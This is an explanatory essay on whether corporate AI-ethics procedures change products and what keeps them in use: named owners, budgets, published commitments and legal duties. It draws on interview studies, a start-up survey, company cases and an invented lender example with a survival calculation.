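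The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had often made their practices routine by formalising the release process, standardising documentation and building tools that other teams could reuse. But the researchers found that these practices often did not change the direction of products. Ethics staff had no authority over the product and depended on support from leaders. They had trouble persuading people to act on harms that had not happened yet, and their aims clashed with the product team's features and deadlines.

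At the lender, this would mean every team answers the postcode question and the models still use postcode. The study can't show how often that happens, because it reports what 26 people in ethics jobs experienced. Those people may also have missed some of their own successes. If a product manager drops a bad idea because he knows the form has a question about it, the ethics team never hears of the idea.

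James Bessen and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by surveying 225 AI start-ups. Fifty-eight per cent had a set of AI principles. The researchers then asked about costly steps companies had taken to follow them, such as dropping training data or turning down business. This is a better test than asking whether a company cares about ethics, because turning away a customer is expensive.

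Start-ups that had raised later rounds of money from institutional investors were more likely to have principles. But start-ups that shared data with large technology firms were more likely to take steps that involved a sacrifice, as were those with experience of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. This fits Wong's emphasis on a company's surroundings, and suggests that investors' interest may lead start-ups to write principles more readily than to make sacrifices. These are only correlations, though, and start-ups that were already careful may have found it easier to get data from a large partner. All the start-ups were also describing their own conduct.

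Newer evidence comes mostly from individual cases. In 2021, Twitter's ethics staff found that its photo-cropping software favoured women over men and white people over Black people, and the company largely stopped cropping photographs that way. Microsoft's reviewers got a radiology tool switched off by default, and the chair of OpenAI's safety committee has testified to two requests for delays. These procedures clearly changed what reached users or when. But companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders don't know how many other products passed through the same procedures unchanged. Deng and colleagues call for studies that follow companies over time. Until such studies exist, it is reasonable to believe that reforms sometimes change products, but not to estimate how often.

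### What makes a change last

A procedure needs at least a named owner. The property company's forgotten "go-live" check is good evidence that a procedure without an owner can fall out of use, but it is only one case. There is less evidence that having an owner is enough to keep a procedure in use, since owners change jobs and may lack authority while they stay.

The owner also needs a budget, which a company can cut without announcing any change of policy. Twitter cut most of its ethics team in November 2022, after it was sold and a year and a half after the work on photographs. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of highly capable AI. It dissolved the team after about ten months. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the company never delivered the computing power. Because a promised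 budget may never arrive, a reformer should ask for the money in this year's plan.

Published commitments have a mixed record. Google's weapons pledge lasted more than six years, and Anthropic's original promise to pause lasted about two and a half. Publication helped in both cases because outsiders could see exactly what the company had withdrawn and demand an explanation. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 AI companies on whether their public behaviour matched their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the average score was just over half. A company may have scored low because it kept a promise without saying so. Still, the signatories of the 2026 accord have made the same sort of promise.

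The evidence is strongest for legal duties, though it is still limited. In the start-up survey, experience of regulation was associated with costly choices. Meta's privacy review, which began with a legal agreement, still exists but is largely automated, since a law can more easily require a review than ensure its quality.

Some laws produce little visible change. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

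A law may help most by making the company restore the other supports when they are lost. Suppose the lender's postcode review needs both an owner and a budget, and ends if it loses either. In this invented example, each year there is a 20% chance that the owner leaves and, independently, a 10% chance that someone cuts the budget. The review's chance of lasting five years is then (0.8 × 0.9)^5, or about 19%. If a regulator checks, so that the lender restores what was lost nine times out of ten, the yearly chance that the review ends falls from 28% to 2.8%, and its chance of lasting five years rises to about 87%. A regulator that never checked would leave that chance at 19%.

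Most reformers can't pass a law, but they can sometimes find someone else outside the company who will notice if the review stops. A bank that buys the lender's loans could write the postcode test into its contract and ask for the results every year. The lender could also agree not to drop the question without giving all staff sixty days' notice and a reason. This clause would require almost nothing of the lender, and a future manager who wanted to drop the question would have to say so while there was still time to object. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a clause works.
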